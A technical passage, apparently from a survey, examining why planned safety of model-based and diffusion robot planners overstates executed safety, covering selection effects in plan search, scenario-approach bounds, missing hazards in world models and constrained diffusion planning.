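*Temporal logic control of general Markov decision processes by approximate policy refinement* (2017) combines the two kinds of error. Its method enlarges a hazardous region by a fixed distance and adds a small probability at every step to account for errors larger than that distance.

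None of these calculations covers a misread constraint, a breach between steps or a command that the robot fails to carry out.

### Predictions that the robot never tests

Most planners use receding-horizon control: they replan before the robot has finished a plan. In Younger's main comparison, the planner predicts ten steps and executes one. Over an episode of 1,000 steps, its chosen plans contain 10,000 predicted states, but the robot tests only the first state of each plan, or 1,000 in total.

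The other 9,000 probably include most of the predicted violations, because a robot safely outside the hazard usually needs several steps to reach it. If the planner then changes the plan, these predictions count as neither correct warnings nor false alarms.

The predictions that the robot tests are the easiest to get right. In Kwon and colleagues' experiment, the obstacle probe's AUC fell from 0.79 after one imagined step to 0.74 after ten. An evaluator who compared predictions with reality only at the first step would overestimate how well the model detects hazards further ahead.

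*Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data* (Vesessook and Yang, ICML 2026 workshop) found that a mismatch between the number of steps planned and the number executed can make a usable model look bad. LeWorldModel-type planners score a plan by its last predicted state. If the planner optimizes $H$ steps but executes fewer, the score applies to a time that the controller never directly reaches. Scoring the state at the end of the executed part instead restored performance on two standard tasks, PushT and TwoRoom. Adding up a cost along the plan substantially restored performance on a broader set of tasks.

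Better timing was not enough on TwoRoom Far Door, a deceptive navigation task. The best planner that used a single latent score reached 26.5%, while a method that moved between waypoints reached 78.8% to 92.7%. Retrieving the nearest example from the data was also a strong baseline, so the waypoint result is not clear evidence of better planning.

These experiments concern reaching goals. Constraints differ somewhat, because a constraint test over all $H$ steps includes both the steps that the robot executes and steps that it may never take. Vesessook and Yang recommend that benchmarks report how often the planner replans and at which time step it scores a plan. A predicted violation rate is hard to interpret without the same information.

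### Which error came first?

When a robot breaks a constraint, several errors may have contributed. Wang and colleagues divide the system into six stages: data collection, the model's internal state, its predictions, the choice of a plan, the execution of that plan, and the feedback used for later updates. They attribute a failure to the earliest stage at which something relevant to safety went wrong and treat the later errors that follow from it as consequences.

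Suppose the training data contain too few sharp turns, so the model mispredicts one, the planner ranks the turn as safe and the robot enters the hazard. Wang and colleagues would attribute this failure to the data. They would attribute it to planning if the model had predicted the entry correctly and the planner had ignored the prediction. The collision looks the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires records of the predicted states, rejected plans and executed actions. Without these records, they leave the cause unresolved. A change to the planner can sometimes prevent a collision caused by poor data, so the earliest error is not always the easiest to correct.

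Many prediction errors have no effect on safety. Wang and colleagues call an error decision-critical if it changes a safety-relevant decision, such as whether a plan is feasible. A 5 cm error that changes a predicted clearance from 0.50 m to 0.45 m will usually not matter. An error of the same size matters if the true clearance is −0.03 m and the model predicts 0.02 m, because the planner then accepts a plan it should have rejected.

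Wang and colleagues also distinguish omitted hazards from underestimated ones. An omitted hazard does not appear in the planner's reward, cost or constraint, so the planner cannot predict a violation from it even if the model forecasts every movement perfectly. An underestimated hazard does appear there, but an error in the predicted state or cost makes it seem smaller or further away than it is. Better prediction can correct this error. A planner-only hazard is part of the constraint by definition, so omission cannot explain why the planner misses a violation of it.

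Kwon and colleagues' driving experiments show how difficult the distinction can be to make. On one route, their planner avoided all nine obstacles when it received their coordinates and none when it did not. But the second version also lacked the penalty for obstacles and several other avoidance mechanisms, so its objective omitted the hazard. In a more informative experiment, they changed the objective to favour latent states typical of clear roads over those typical of roads with obstacles. The new objective separated the two kinds of state correctly when the model had a camera image, yet the planner still avoided no obstacles. This fits their explanation that the model stops representing the obstacle during the rollout, although the new term may also have been too weak to change the choice of plan.

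The survey sorts safety evidence into four levels, according to how far it reaches from the model's predictions towards lasting use.

| Level | What the evidence covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Accuracy of predictions and of stated uncertainty | The probe's AUC falls from 0.85 to 0.71 over 15 imagined steps |
| Planning | Effect of the predictions on the choice of plan | Younger's planner certifies 97% of its steps with no margin |
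| Behaviour | Results of executed actions | 57% of the same episodes end in a real violation |
| Operation | Safety over long use and under changing conditions | The time a robot in service needs to detect a fault and recover |

Predicted and real violation rates are evidence about planning and behaviour, respectively. Wang and colleagues warn that success at either level does not establish success at the other. For example, a robot may finish a test without a collision because its route never came near a hazard missing from the model.

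## Does searching for a safe plan make its prediction less reliable?

A planner compares many plans and executes the one with the best forecast. A plan can have the best forecast because it is good or because the model's error happens to favour it, and the search cannot distinguish the two cases. Even if the model's errors average zero over all the plans considered, they tend to make the chosen plan look better than it is. This selection effect is strongest when good plans are scarce.

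### A lucky error among bad plans

In the disc example, let every candidate plan really take the robot 0.10 m inside the edge. The model predicts the clearance of plan $i$, in metres, as

$$\hat h_i = -0.10 + \eta_i ,$$

where the errors $\eta_i$ are independent and normal, with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1 m. A plan looks safe only if its error exceeds 0.10 m, which has a probability of 15.9%. With $n$ plans, the chance that at least one looks safe is

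$$1-(1-0.159)^n ,$$

or 82% for 10 plans and practically 100% for 500. The planner then reports no predicted violation, and the robot enters the disc every time.

Of the 500 plans, the one with the highest predicted clearance has a prediction of about +0.20 m on average. If real clearances were scattered evenly around the predicted ones, a plan with that prediction would enter the disc in only 2.3% of passes. That assumption is reasonable when good and bad plans are about equally common. Here there are no good plans, so any prediction that a plan is safe is wrong.

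Usually the batch contains some safe plans, and the result depends on how the planner chooses among those that pass its test. Suppose that 450 of 500 plans cut 0.10 m into the disc and the other 50 clear it by 0.10 m, with the same errors as before. About 71 of the unsafe plans and 42 of the safe ones then pass. If cutting across the disc is quicker and the planner takes the quickest plan that passes, the robot enters the disc practically every time. If the planner instead takes the plan with the largest predicted clearance, it picks a safe one about 98% of the time. Younger's sampling planners resemble the planner that takes the quickest plan, because they use the constraint as a filter and rank the plans that pass by predicted return.

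### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the effect in business decisions, where analysts estimate the value of several projects and recommend the one with the highest estimate. It shows that a manager who takes the estimates at face value should expect the chosen project to be worth less than its estimate, even if each estimate is unbiased. In the simplest example, three options all have a true value of zero, and each estimate has a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. Similarly, if a planner chooses among three equally good plans for passing the disc, and each clearance estimate has a standard deviation of 10 cm, it will overestimate the chosen plan's clearance by 8.5 cm on average. With 30 such plans, the average overestimate is about 20 cm.

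The curse weakens when the options differ in true value, because the best one then tends to be chosen for that value. It weakens more slowly than the 2006 paper stated. In *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), Smith and Winkler report that a simulation error had made the disappointment look too small. The table gives some of their figures for three options, with gaps and disappointment measured in standard deviations of the estimates.

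| Gap between true values | Best option chosen | Disappointment, 2006 | Disappointment, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.00 | 0.07 |

At a gap of 2, the manager chooses correctly 92% of the time, but the winning estimate is 0.21 too high on average. A planner can likewise pick the right plan but overstate its clearance, in this case by about 2 cm.

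### Errors that similar plans share

The calculation for 500 plans assumed independent errors. But if the floor is more slippery than the model assumes, the forecast will be wrong in much the same way for every plan that turns left at the disc. To see how much this matters, we can split each error into a part common to all plans and a part specific to each, keeping the total standard deviation at 0.1 m. The correlation between two plans' errors is then the fraction of the variance that comes from the common part. All the plans in the table would actually enter the disc.

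| Correlation between errors | At least one of 10 looks safe | At least one of 500 looks safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82% | about 100% |
| 0.5 | 54% | 94% |
| 0.9 | 30% | 48% |
| 1 | 16% | 16% |

With a correlation of 1, searching through 500 plans is no more misleading than looking at one. But 16% of the time, all 500 bad plans look safe together, and comparing them doesn't reveal the problem.

The cross-entropy method samples each new batch of plans around the best plans from the previous batch, so its candidates become more alike from round to round. This leaves fewer independent chances for a prediction error to make a plan look better than it is, but it also concentrates the search around any such error it has already found. Pham and Bera (2026), in *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models*, report a possible example on PushT, a task in which the planner pushes a T-shaped block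 into place. Over successive rounds, the method lowered the predicted cost of its plan to 4.40, below the 4.75 of an expert's plan. Meanwhile, the plan moved steadily away from the expert's actions, and its largest command grew to 2.32 times the expert's largest. This is a single example, and the figures do not show whether the plan failed.

Pham and Bera's own planner also decodes the predicted final state into physical quantities and requires these to match the goal. Mean success on four tasks rose from 77.5% to 94.8%, though a different optimizer and a learned starting point for the search also contributed. A second test gives limited protection when the search is large. If two tests of the disc had independent errors, a bad plan would pass both only 2.5% of the time, but among 500 independent bad plans, at least one would almost certainly pass both. In Pham and Bera's planner, the two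 tests use the same rollout, so an error in the rollout can make both tests wrong.

### An exact result for convex problems

For one class of problems, mathematicians have worked out how optimistic a search can be. The scenario approach deals with decisions that must satisfy a constraint under uncertain conditions. As *Sequential Randomized Algorithms for Convex Optimization in the Presence of Uncertainty* (2013) sets it out, one draws $N$ random samples $q^{(1)},\dots,q^{(N)}$ of the uncertain conditions and solves

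$$\min_{\theta}\; c^{\top}\theta \quad\text{subject to}\quad f(\theta,q^{(i)})\le 0,\quad i=1,\dots,N .$$

For a robot, $\theta$ would hold the $d$ adjustable numbers in a plan, and each $q^{(i)}$ would be one possible course of wind, slip and sensor noise. The solution satisfies all $N$ constraints by construction, so its violation rate in the sample is zero. Its true violation probability $V$ is the chance that it breaks the constraint under a fresh draw of the conditions. Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs* (2008), found the exact distribution of $V$ for the least favourable problems of this kind. It implies

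$$\mathbb{E}[V]\le \frac{d}{N+1}.$$

For $d=10$ and $N=500$ the limit is 10/501, or about 2%.

We can derive the formula by drawing $N+1$ samples and setting one aside at random. The solution for the other $N$ can violate the constraint from that sample only if adding the sample back would change the solution. In a convex problem with $d$ variables, at most $d$ of the $N+1$ samples can have that property. Each sample is equally likely to be the one set aside, so the chance of a violation is at most $d/(N+1)$. For example, with $d=1$, if an engineer sets a safety distance equal to the largest of $N$ recorded errors, the next error exceeds it with probability $1/(N+1)$.

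The 2% limit applies to the average of $V$ over possible samples. $V$ can be higher for an unlucky sample, but under the exact distribution the chance that it exceeds 3% is at most about 7%. More adjustable numbers let the solver fit the particular sample more closely, so with $d=100$ the limit on the average rises to 20%. If someone had fixed the plan before drawing the samples, the violation rate in the sample would be an unbiased estimate of $V$.

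*Distributed Random Convex Programming via Constraints Consensus* (2012) points out that such bounds hold whatever the distribution of the uncertain conditions, as long as the samples are drawn independently from it. The constraint must be convex in $\theta$ for every fixed $q$, and the sampled problem must always have a solution, normally a unique one.

A planner with a learned model usually fails to meet several of the requirements. Staying outside a disc isn't a convex constraint, since the average of two safe routes can cross the disc. A neural network's predictions aren't convex in the actions either. The most serious problem is that the samples must come from the real world's uncertainty. A world model that predicts one next state provides no samples, and one that predicts a distribution provides samples only from that distribution, which may be wrong.

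The two uses of the number 500 are easy to confuse. In the scenario approach, $N$ is the number of conditions that one plan must withstand, so a larger $N$ makes the result more reliable. In a sampling planner, the batch size is the number of plans being compared, and a larger batch makes the planner more likely to choose a plan that looks safer than it is because of a prediction error.

Later work has relaxed the convexity requirement. *Performance Bounds for the Scenario Approach* (2013) extends the theory to one class of non-convex programs, and *Probabilistic feasibility guarantees for solution sets to uncertain variational inequalities* (2020) describes an extension to decision problems in general, where risk is assessed after the solution is known. Under either extension, a model's own forecasts are still not samples of the real world.

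### Errors where the model has no data

Independent random errors do less harm than a neural network's errors can, because even the most favorable of many random errors is only a few standard deviations from the mean. A neural network's errors are typically small where training data were plentiful but can be very large elsewhere, and a search over actions can reach those places.

You, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models*, analyse planners that pick the action sequence with the lowest predicted cost, where cost is the distance between the final latent state and the goal. Let $\hat D(u)$ be the predicted cost of a plan $u$ and $D(u)$ its true cost. Let $\hat u$ be the plan that the planner picks and $u^\star$ the truly best one. Then

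$$D(\hat u)-D(u^\star)\le 2\,\sup_u|\hat D(u)-D(u)| .$$

If $g$ is the largest gap between any plan's predicted and true cost, the true cost of $\hat u$ is at most $g$ above its predicted cost. That predicted cost is no higher than the predicted cost of $u^\star$, which is at most $g$ above the true cost of $u^\star$. The true cost of $\hat u$ is therefore at most $2g$ above that of $u^\star$. A low average error on recorded data does not limit $g$, because the largest gap may occur at a single plan unlike anything in the training data.

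You et al. call a plan a hole if its predicted cost is low and its true cost is high, and they argue that only such underestimates do harm. But their inequality also has a term for overestimating the cost of the best plan, which can make the planner reject it. The asymmetry is clearer for a constraint. If the model never overestimates a candidate's clearance by more than $\delta$, a plan that passes the test takes the robot at most $\delta$ into the disc. If the model underestimates clearance, the planner rejects safe plans and loses reward, but the robot stays outside the disc as long as the search still finds a safe plan that passes.

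Tests of the theory used PushT and a navigation task, with a cross-entropy planner that drew 300 action sequences per round. Three PushT models trained in the same way had similar prediction losses on held-out data (0.0089 to 0.0103), but their success rates ranged from 78% to 92%. Across the runs, this loss had a rank correlation of 0.024 with success, while a score for accuracy on the states reached by the planner's candidate plans had a correlation of 0.62.

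This evidence is thin, as You and colleagues acknowledge, because there were only three training runs per setting. Choosing models by the new score did not work better than choosing them by success. They also compare two checkpoints from one training run. The one with the lowest loss succeeded in 90% of trials, while the most successful one reached 98%. But the 98% is the highest of several noisy results, so part of that difference may itself be a selection effect. All of these figures measure success at reaching a goal, not at avoiding a hazard.

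In artificial systems whose true costs could be calculated, the planner's choice added no extra cost when the system was linear or when actions kept the state within the training data. When neither was true, the extra cost grew with the system's nonlinearity and reached 11.9, compared with a theoretical limit of 564. The theory predicts when the extra cost will appear much better than it predicts how large it will be.

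### A wall missing from the model

A model can also be exactly right almost everywhere and wrong about one rare event. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule*, studied this with code world models, which are simulators that a language model writes as ordinary programs. The pipeline accepts a program if it reproduces a sample of recorded runs, and a planner then uses the program to search for a plan. In one task, a cart on a track can collect a small reward on the left or a large one on the right, but a wall blocks the way to the right. The program describes the cart perfectly but omits the wall.

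If a random run touches the wall with probability $r$, a sample of $N$ independent runs misses it with probability $(1-r)^N$. With the wall at position 8, about 1% of random runs touched it, so 40 runs have a 66% chance of all missing it. In 300 such tests, the program without the wall passed 66.7% of the time. A stricter tolerance would not have helped, because the program made no error on runs that missed the wall.

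When the planner searched for the best actions, it drove the cart into the wall in every episode, though this happened only 1% of the time in the test. At each step it drew about 200 action sequences and chose to drive right, because the model predicted that this would lead to the large reward. It replanned at every step but kept choosing the same plan, because nothing in the procedure corrected the model. It earned an average of 0.02 per episode, compared with 17.77 for the same planner with the true dynamics.

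Aguilar Martín then had two versions of GPT-5.4 write the programs from a specification that did not mention the wall. For all 20 distinct samples without a contact, they wrote a program that had no wall, passed the test and misled the planner. When the sample included a contact, both versions wrote the correct rule every time in this setting. When the obstacle was a region in a plane, none of 156 programs contained the right rule, although the samples included contacts.

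This exact form of the failure is specific to programs. Aguilar Martín proves that if a model's output cannot change too steeply with its input, a large error at one point must spread over a minimum volume around it, where a test is more likely to find it. For such models, he showed that in part of the state space the 40 runs would rule out an error as large as the missing wall. Only 1.9% of the misled planner's queries fell in that part, so the test mostly checked states that the planner never used.

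### Replanning around refuted predictions

Changing only the planner recovered some of the loss. After every real step, Aguilar Martín's modified planner compares the model's prediction with the observed result. If they differ, it marks the wrongly predicted position and then cuts off any later imagined run that passes near it. On the cart and on a pendulum with a hard stop, one contact was enough in all eleven settings.

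The recovery was incomplete because the first contact took time to happen. Lost return is measured as a share of the gap between the returns from planning with true dynamics and from random actions. For the cart with the wall at 8, the loss fell from 1.03 to 0.70, and the first contact came about 25 steps into an 80-step episode. For the pendulum, whose first contact came sooner, the loss fell from about 1 to between 0.11 and 0.21.

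The results were worse in the plane, with two circular patches that stop whatever enters them. With the patches at three increasing distances, the loss fell from about 1.01 to 0.26, 0.54 and 0.86. At the farthest setting, 7 of 20 episodes failed outright. When a mark lay right beside the vehicle, every imagined run was cut off at its first step, and the planner chose the run that ended farthest from the mark. On a line that means retreating, but in a plane it can also mean driving on through the patch, so the vehicle stayed stuck at the edge. In one episode the planner placed 24 marks in a row on the same spot.

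This remedy has two limits when the hazard exists only in the planner. It can prevent contacts only after one has occurred, which is too late if the first entry already counts as a violation. It also relies on the obstacle changing the robot's motion to reveal that the prediction was wrong, and an imaginary disc has no effect on motion. When a robot enters the disc, an error shows up only if the robot's position differs from the predicted one. A neural network's predictions are slightly off at every step, so the planner would need some threshold for which errors to mark.

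### Searches that were not fooled

The same study contains evidence that a search does not always exploit a faulty model. Aguilar Martín ran the cross-entropy method on the cart and pendulum programs with the missing wall or stop. Its average loss stayed between −0.02 and +0.02 in all eleven settings. With the wall at 8, about 0.001% of its imagined runs crossed the missing wall, compared with 7.7% for the first planner, which always included runs at constant full power. The cross-entropy planner rarely crossed because it failed to find the imaginary reward behind the wall, and the same weakness could make it miss a real reward. The result comes from one configuration of the method.

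Younger tested whether a stronger optimizer exploits a learned model's errors more. His planner follows the model's gradients, which might lead it to the plans whose returns the model overestimates most. For each executed plan, he subtracted the discounted return the robot then received from the return the model had predicted. The predicted returns were too high for every planner, by similar amounts: 2.05 to 2.19 with a ten-step horizon, 2.20 to 2.44 with 20 steps and 2.41 to 2.56 with 30. The overestimate for his main planner, which refines a sampled plan, was within the samplers' range at the two shorter horizons. At 30 steps it was 0.02 above that range, well within the statistical uncertainty.

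Much of this optimism probably doesn't come from the search. Younger trained the network that estimates later rewards to predict above the average outcome in the data, so he expected it to overpredict. In his experiments, batches 128 times as large as the 512-sequence batches also did not lower the samplers' violation rates. If errors were independent and all plans equally good, the chosen plan's favourable error would grow only from about 3.0 to 4.3 standard deviations, so an increase in violations from chance errors alone would be hard to detect.

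A model could predict return without bias and still overestimate the clearance of the chosen plans. Return adds up rewards over many steps, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. Clearance depends only on the closest point, where an error of a few centimetres can decide whether the robot violates the constraint.

Younger's measurement could not have detected this because he used only steps at least 299 steps before the end of an episode, to capture nearly all of the later reward. His episodes end at the first violation, so this excluded every plan executed shortly before one, including all the plans that led the robot into a hazard within their ten-step horizon.

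## What happens when a path planned around a test-time obstacle is executed?

Most of the planners discussed so far propose actions and predict the states that follow. Many diffusion planners instead generate a whole path of states, and a separate program then looks for actions that will produce it. An obstacle is easy to add at test time because the planner can push the path out of it during generation. But the robot may be unable to follow the corrected path.

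### From noise to a path to actions

Engineers train a diffusion model by adding random noise to recorded paths in many small steps until only noise remains, and teaching a neural network to undo the noise one step at a time. To plan, they start from noise and apply the network repeatedly, given the robot's current state and goal. The result is a path $\tau=(x_0,\dots,x_H)$. Several of the systems below build on Diffuser, a planner that Michael Janner and colleagues introduced in 2022.

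Because generation takes many steps, the planner can correct the path after each one. Zhang, Papachristodoulou and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Diffusers for Safe Planning and Control*, write one version as

$$\tau^{j-1}=\Pi_{\mathcal C}\left(\tau^{j}+\frac{\beta_j}{2}\nabla\log p(\tau^{j})+\sqrt{\beta_j}\,z\right).$$

Here $j$ counts the remaining denoising steps. The gradient term moves the path towards paths like those in the training data, $z$ is fresh random noise and $\beta_j$ sets the size of the step. The projection $\Pi_{\mathcal C}$ then replaces the result with the nearest path that satisfies the constraint. The network doesn't change, so a new obstacle requires no retraining.

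To turn the path into actions, Zhang and colleagues use an inverse-dynamics model, a network that estimates which action leads from one state to the next. They assume that such a model exists for the robot and that the robot's actions have no limits. A motor with a maximum torque breaks the second assumption, and correcting the path to avoid the obstacle can also produce a path that no actions could achieve.

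Suppose a generated path runs straight through the centre of the 0.2 m radius disc. Four of its states lie inside: 0.15 m and 0.05 m before the centre, and 0.05 m and 0.15 m beyond it. Moving each state to the nearest point on the edge puts the first two on the near side and the last two on the far side. All four now have zero clearance, so the planner counts no violation. But the path jumps 0.4 m between the second state and the third, and a robot that can cover only 0.1 m per step will drive into the disc when it tries to follow the path.

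In real planners, later denoising steps reduce this effect by pulling neighbouring states back together. The outcome depends on whether that pull is stronger than the push from the constraint.

### SafeDiffuser and its maze obstacles

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDiffuser*, proposed an early and much-copied way to impose such a constraint. They require

$$b(x_k)\ge 0 \quad\text{for every } k=0,\dots,H,$$

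where $b$ is positive outside the obstacle and negative inside. To enforce it they borrow the control barrier function, a tool from control theory that limits how fast a system may approach the edge of its safe region. Normally the rule applies to the motion of a machine. Xiao and colleagues apply it to the denoising process instead. At each denoising step, a small optimization finds the change $u_k$ to each state that is closest to the network's own change and satisfies

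$$\frac{db}{dx_k}\,u_k+\alpha(b(x_k))\ge 0 ,$$

where $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. A state inside the obstacle must move outwards, and a state outside may approach the edge only ever more slowly.

Their theorem says that the finished path meets the constraint "with almost probability 1". It covers only the states listed in the path, and they leave the motion between those states to a lower-level controller. The rule can also trap states on the wrong side of an obstacle, so two of their three variants relax the constraint early in generation and tighten it by the end.

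The maze experiments used two obstacles, an ellipse and a squarer shape with the same kind of formula. For the ellipse,

$$b(x,y)=\left(\frac{x-x_0}{a}\right)^2+\left(\frac{y-y_0}{c}\right)^2-1 .$$

Xiao and colleagues define both obstacles as specifications on the planned path and describe no change to the maze simulator, so the obstacles appear to have existed only in the planner. For each method, they report a score for meeting the specification, a task score and the computing time, but not how often the moving agent entered an obstacle.

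The specification score must be at least zero. Plain Diffuser scored −0.983 on the ellipse. If this is the lowest value of $b$ along the path, the path came very close to the ellipse's centre, where $b$ is −1. Its distance from the centre was at most 13% of the distance from centre to edge. The SafeDiffuser variants scored zero or very slightly below it. Xiao and colleagues suggest the small negative scores may come from computation errors or the gaps between planned states.

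A score of zero means the path touches the obstacle's edge. If the robot's error at that point is unbiased and symmetric, as in the earlier disc example, the robot enters the obstacle about half the time.

In another experiment, the constraint did correspond to something in the simulator. A robot arm had to keep its joints within limits, which helped it avoid collisions in a physics engine. Its average reward rose from 0.650 with plain Diffuser to 0.925 with SafeDiffuser, and Xiao and colleagues suggest that fewer collisions may explain the gain. In their conclusion, they identify "a gap between planning and control" as an open problem.

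### Planned and executed violations side by side

Zhang and colleagues measured both sides of that gap on two simulated robots, the one-legged Hopper and the snake-like Swimmer. The constraint was a speed limit on one joint, which an evaluator can check without adding any object to the simulator. They also required the clearance $h$ from the limit to satisfy

$$h(x_{k+1})\ge(1-\alpha)\,h(x_k)$$

from each planned state to the next. This has the same form as Younger's rule that clearance may shrink by no more than 5% per step. The planner generates a new path at every step, and the robot executes one action from it.

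They compared three ways of imposing the constraint. The projected method uses the formula given earlier. The primal-dual method adds a penalty whose weight rises while the path breaks the constraint, and the augmented Lagrangian method adds a squared penalty as well. One of the baselines, Conditional Diffuser, receives the constraint as an input to its network.

| Method | Hopper, planned | Hopper, executed | Hopper, rate | Swimmer, planned | Swimmer, executed | Swimmer, rate |
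|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuser | 2.55 | 2.61 | 4.82% | 8.38 | 1.12 | 1.30% |
| Conditional Diffuser | 1.06 | 1.38 | 4.74% | 8.02 | 1.00 | 1.11% |
| SafeDiffuser | 0.00 | – | – | 0.00 | – | – |
| Projected | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.29% | 0.00 | 0.61 | 0.81% |
| Primal-dual | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.41% | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.07% |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.09% | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.03% |

The planned and executed columns give amounts of violation, and the rates are for execution. SafeDiffuser's two zeros are for planned paths only. Zhang and colleagues explain that they left its other cells blank because the method applies only to the planning stage. So the zeros can't be compared with the other methods' figures for execution.

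A plan with no violations does not guarantee that the robot will stay within the limit. The projected method also had no planned violations on either robot, yet both robots broke the limit in execution. On Swimmer, it had the lowest planned violation of the three new methods but the highest executed violation, 0.61 with a standard error of 0.25. The two penalty methods had small planned violations and almost none in execution. On Hopper, the executed violations were too close to separate the methods, since each average comes from only ten random environments.

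The planned and executed amounts of violation aren't directly comparable, as with other planners that replan before the robot finishes a path. This may partly explain why plain Diffuser planned 8.38 units of violation on Swimmer and executed 1.12. The swimmer may also have been unable to reach the speeds in the generated paths. Comparing methods within one column is safer.

Tracking error, one of the general causes discussed earlier, may explain why the projected method does worse in execution. In a two-dimensional illustration, Zhang and colleagues show that the method's samples bunch up on the edge of the permitted region, while those of the penalty methods spread out further. A path on the edge has no room for tracking error. This explanation fits the Swimmer results, but the experiment did not test it.

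In a third task, a simulated ball had to run without hitting another moving ball, and the planner knew only the other ball's current position. The violation rate in execution was 37.7% for plain Diffuser, 25.8% for the projected method, 2.2% for primal-dual and 1.6% for augmented Lagrangian. Zhang and colleagues don't report violations in the plans for this task, so it is unclear how much of the 25.8% could have been detected before execution.

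### Walls, unsafe regions and timeouts

A constraint can also cause a different kind of failure. In *Graph-Guided Safe Diffuser*, Yang, Lee and Han (2026) tested several diffusion planners in a simulated maze with a circular unsafe region, one unit in radius, near a narrow corner. Every planner ran the same 100 episodes, with random starts and goals. They measured planned clearance as the smallest signed distance between the generated path and the edge of the circle, and sorted failures during execution by cause.

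| Method | Planned clearance | Success | Hit a wall | Entered unsafe region | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuser, no constraint | −0.924 | 52% | 26% | 21% | 1% |
| Truncation | about 0 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 0% |
| SafeDiffuser | +0.010 | 36% | 40% | 23% | 1% |
| Graph-Guided Safe Diffuser | +0.770 | 98% | 2% | 0% | 0% |

Truncation clips states back to the permitted side during generation. Like SafeDiffuser, it removed the violation from the planned paths, but neither method made the executed paths enter the unsafe region less often. SafeDiffuser's rate of 23% is indistinguishable from the 21% for Diffuser, which uses no constraint, with 100 episodes, and truncation's 33% looks worse than both. Wall collisions rose under both constrained methods. Measuring only entries into the unsafe region would miss most of SafeDiffuser's drop in success.

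The planned clearance is a single number for 100 episodes. It can hardly be an average, because Diffuser's −0.924 is close to −1, the value at the centre of the circle, yet 52% of Diffuser's episodes succeeded without entering the region. It is more likely the worst value over all episodes. If so, none of SafeDiffuser's planned states lay inside the circle, and all 23 of its failures were missed violations.

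Each episode in the table has only one outcome, so a robot that hits a wall early may never enter the circle. Among episodes without a wall failure, 23 of 60 (38%) ended in the unsafe region with SafeDiffuser, compared with 21 of 74 (28%) with Diffuser. These shares come from different sets of episodes, so they only weakly suggest that wall collisions prevented some entries into the circle.

Yang and colleagues ran the competing methods themselves, closely following the published code. They also put the circle in a difficult place, between walls, where a small sideways correction can push a path into a new obstacle. SafeDiffuser may perform better in open space.

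They explain the failures with a theorem about what they call manifold rupture. Recorded paths form a thin set within the space of all possible paths, because most sequences of positions are not motions that the robot can make. The denoising network pulls a path towards this set with a strength of at most $C_s$. Let $d$ be the path's current distance from the set, $f_\perp$ the part of the safety push that points away from it, and $R$ a bound on the effects of noise and curvature. If

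$$d\,(\lVert f_\perp\rVert-C_s)>\tfrac12 R ,$$

then for small enough steps the expected squared distance from the recorded paths grows. The path may avoid the circle and yet require motions that the robot can't perform, as in the example with the 0.4 m jump.

Their own planner groups recorded states into the nodes of a graph, links nodes that the recordings connect, and deletes the nodes inside the unsafe region. It then finds the shortest route through the remaining nodes and uses diffusion only to fill in short stretches between them, without pushing paths during generation. Zero entries in 100 episodes is a strong result, but the true rate could still be as high as about 3%.

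A second theorem limits how far the generated path strays from the graph route. With $M$ stretches, a local margin $\delta$, a path of duration $H$ and random deviations of scale $\sigma$, the probability that some stretch exceeds the margin is at most

$$2M\exp\left(-\frac{2M\delta^2}{\sigma^2H}\right).$$

If $2\delta^2/(\sigma^2H)=0.5$, the bound is above 1 for two stretches, and so uninformative, but it falls to 13% for ten and 0.2% for twenty. The bound assumes that the stretches are independent and that the errors in each behave like a random walk pinned at both ends. It covers only the generated path and doesn't limit how far the robot strays from it.

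Planned clearance predicts success only weakly, even among versions of this planner. Yang and colleagues trained nine versions, each with a different value of one setting. All nine had a planned clearance above 0.5, and their success rates ranged from 85% to 98%. The version with the largest clearance, 0.885, succeeded in 88% of episodes, while the most successful version had a clearance of 0.770. The rank correlation between clearance and success was only about 0.26. Once plans pass well clear of the circle, most of the remaining failures probably have other causes.

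### Different ways to score the same obstacle course

In *DiRecT*, Giaretta, Li and Azizan (2026) use an obstacle course from D3IL, a benchmark for robots that learn from human demonstrations. A robot arm must move its tip past six pillars to a goal line. They train a diffusion model on the demonstrations and add flat and circular boundaries at test time. The arm executes part of each path before the planner replans. They run each method 100 times and report two rates, the share of trials that respect both the pillars and the added boundaries (safety) and the share that reach the goal in time (success). They report that only their own method stayed both safe and successful from all starting positions.

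*P3* (2026) uses the same course and two kinds of maze, one with a forbidden disc at the turn of a U-shaped corridor. Its main measure, clean success, is the share of trials that reach the goal without breaking any added constraint.

The two ways of scoring can rank planners differently. An arm that never leaves its starting point has a safety rate of 100% and a clean success rate of zero. The clean success rate also can't be calculated from separate rates for staying safe and reaching the goal. If 90% of trials are safe and 80% reach the goal, the share that do both could be anywhere from 70% to 80%.

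*P3*, like Younger's experiments, counts only crossings of the hazard's real edge as violations, however much extra clearance the planner keeps. Treating that clearance as part of the hazard would count some harmless passes as violations and penalize the planners that keep the most clearance.

Both systems model the arm's desired position as well as its actual one. The desired position is a command to the arm's controller, and the arm may lag behind it or cut a corner. An evaluator therefore needs the measured positions to tell whether the arm crossed the boundary, because checking the desired positions only tests the plan.

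### Moving the constraint closer to the motion

SafeDiffuser applies its barrier rule across denoising steps, and Zhang and colleagues apply theirs across the states of the planned path. A filter between the planner and the motors can apply the same kind of rule during execution, using the robot's measured position. Suppose the robot is 10 cm from the disc and the rule lets it close at most half of that distance in one step. If the planned move is 8 cm towards the disc, the filter shortens it to 5 cm. The filter uses a new measurement at the next step, so it does not depend on the rest of the path being accurate.

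Errors in the measurement and in the response to a single command remain. The filter may also stop a robot whose path leads through the disc, which turns a violation into a timeout. If the filter is active during a test, the real violation rate measures the planner and filter together. Yang and colleagues recommend adding such filters to their planner because short stretches do not guarantee safety. In their walking experiments, a robot could drift into a state whose node the planner had deleted as unsafe, which left the search without a starting point. They added a recovery step that first looks for a safe neighbouring node.

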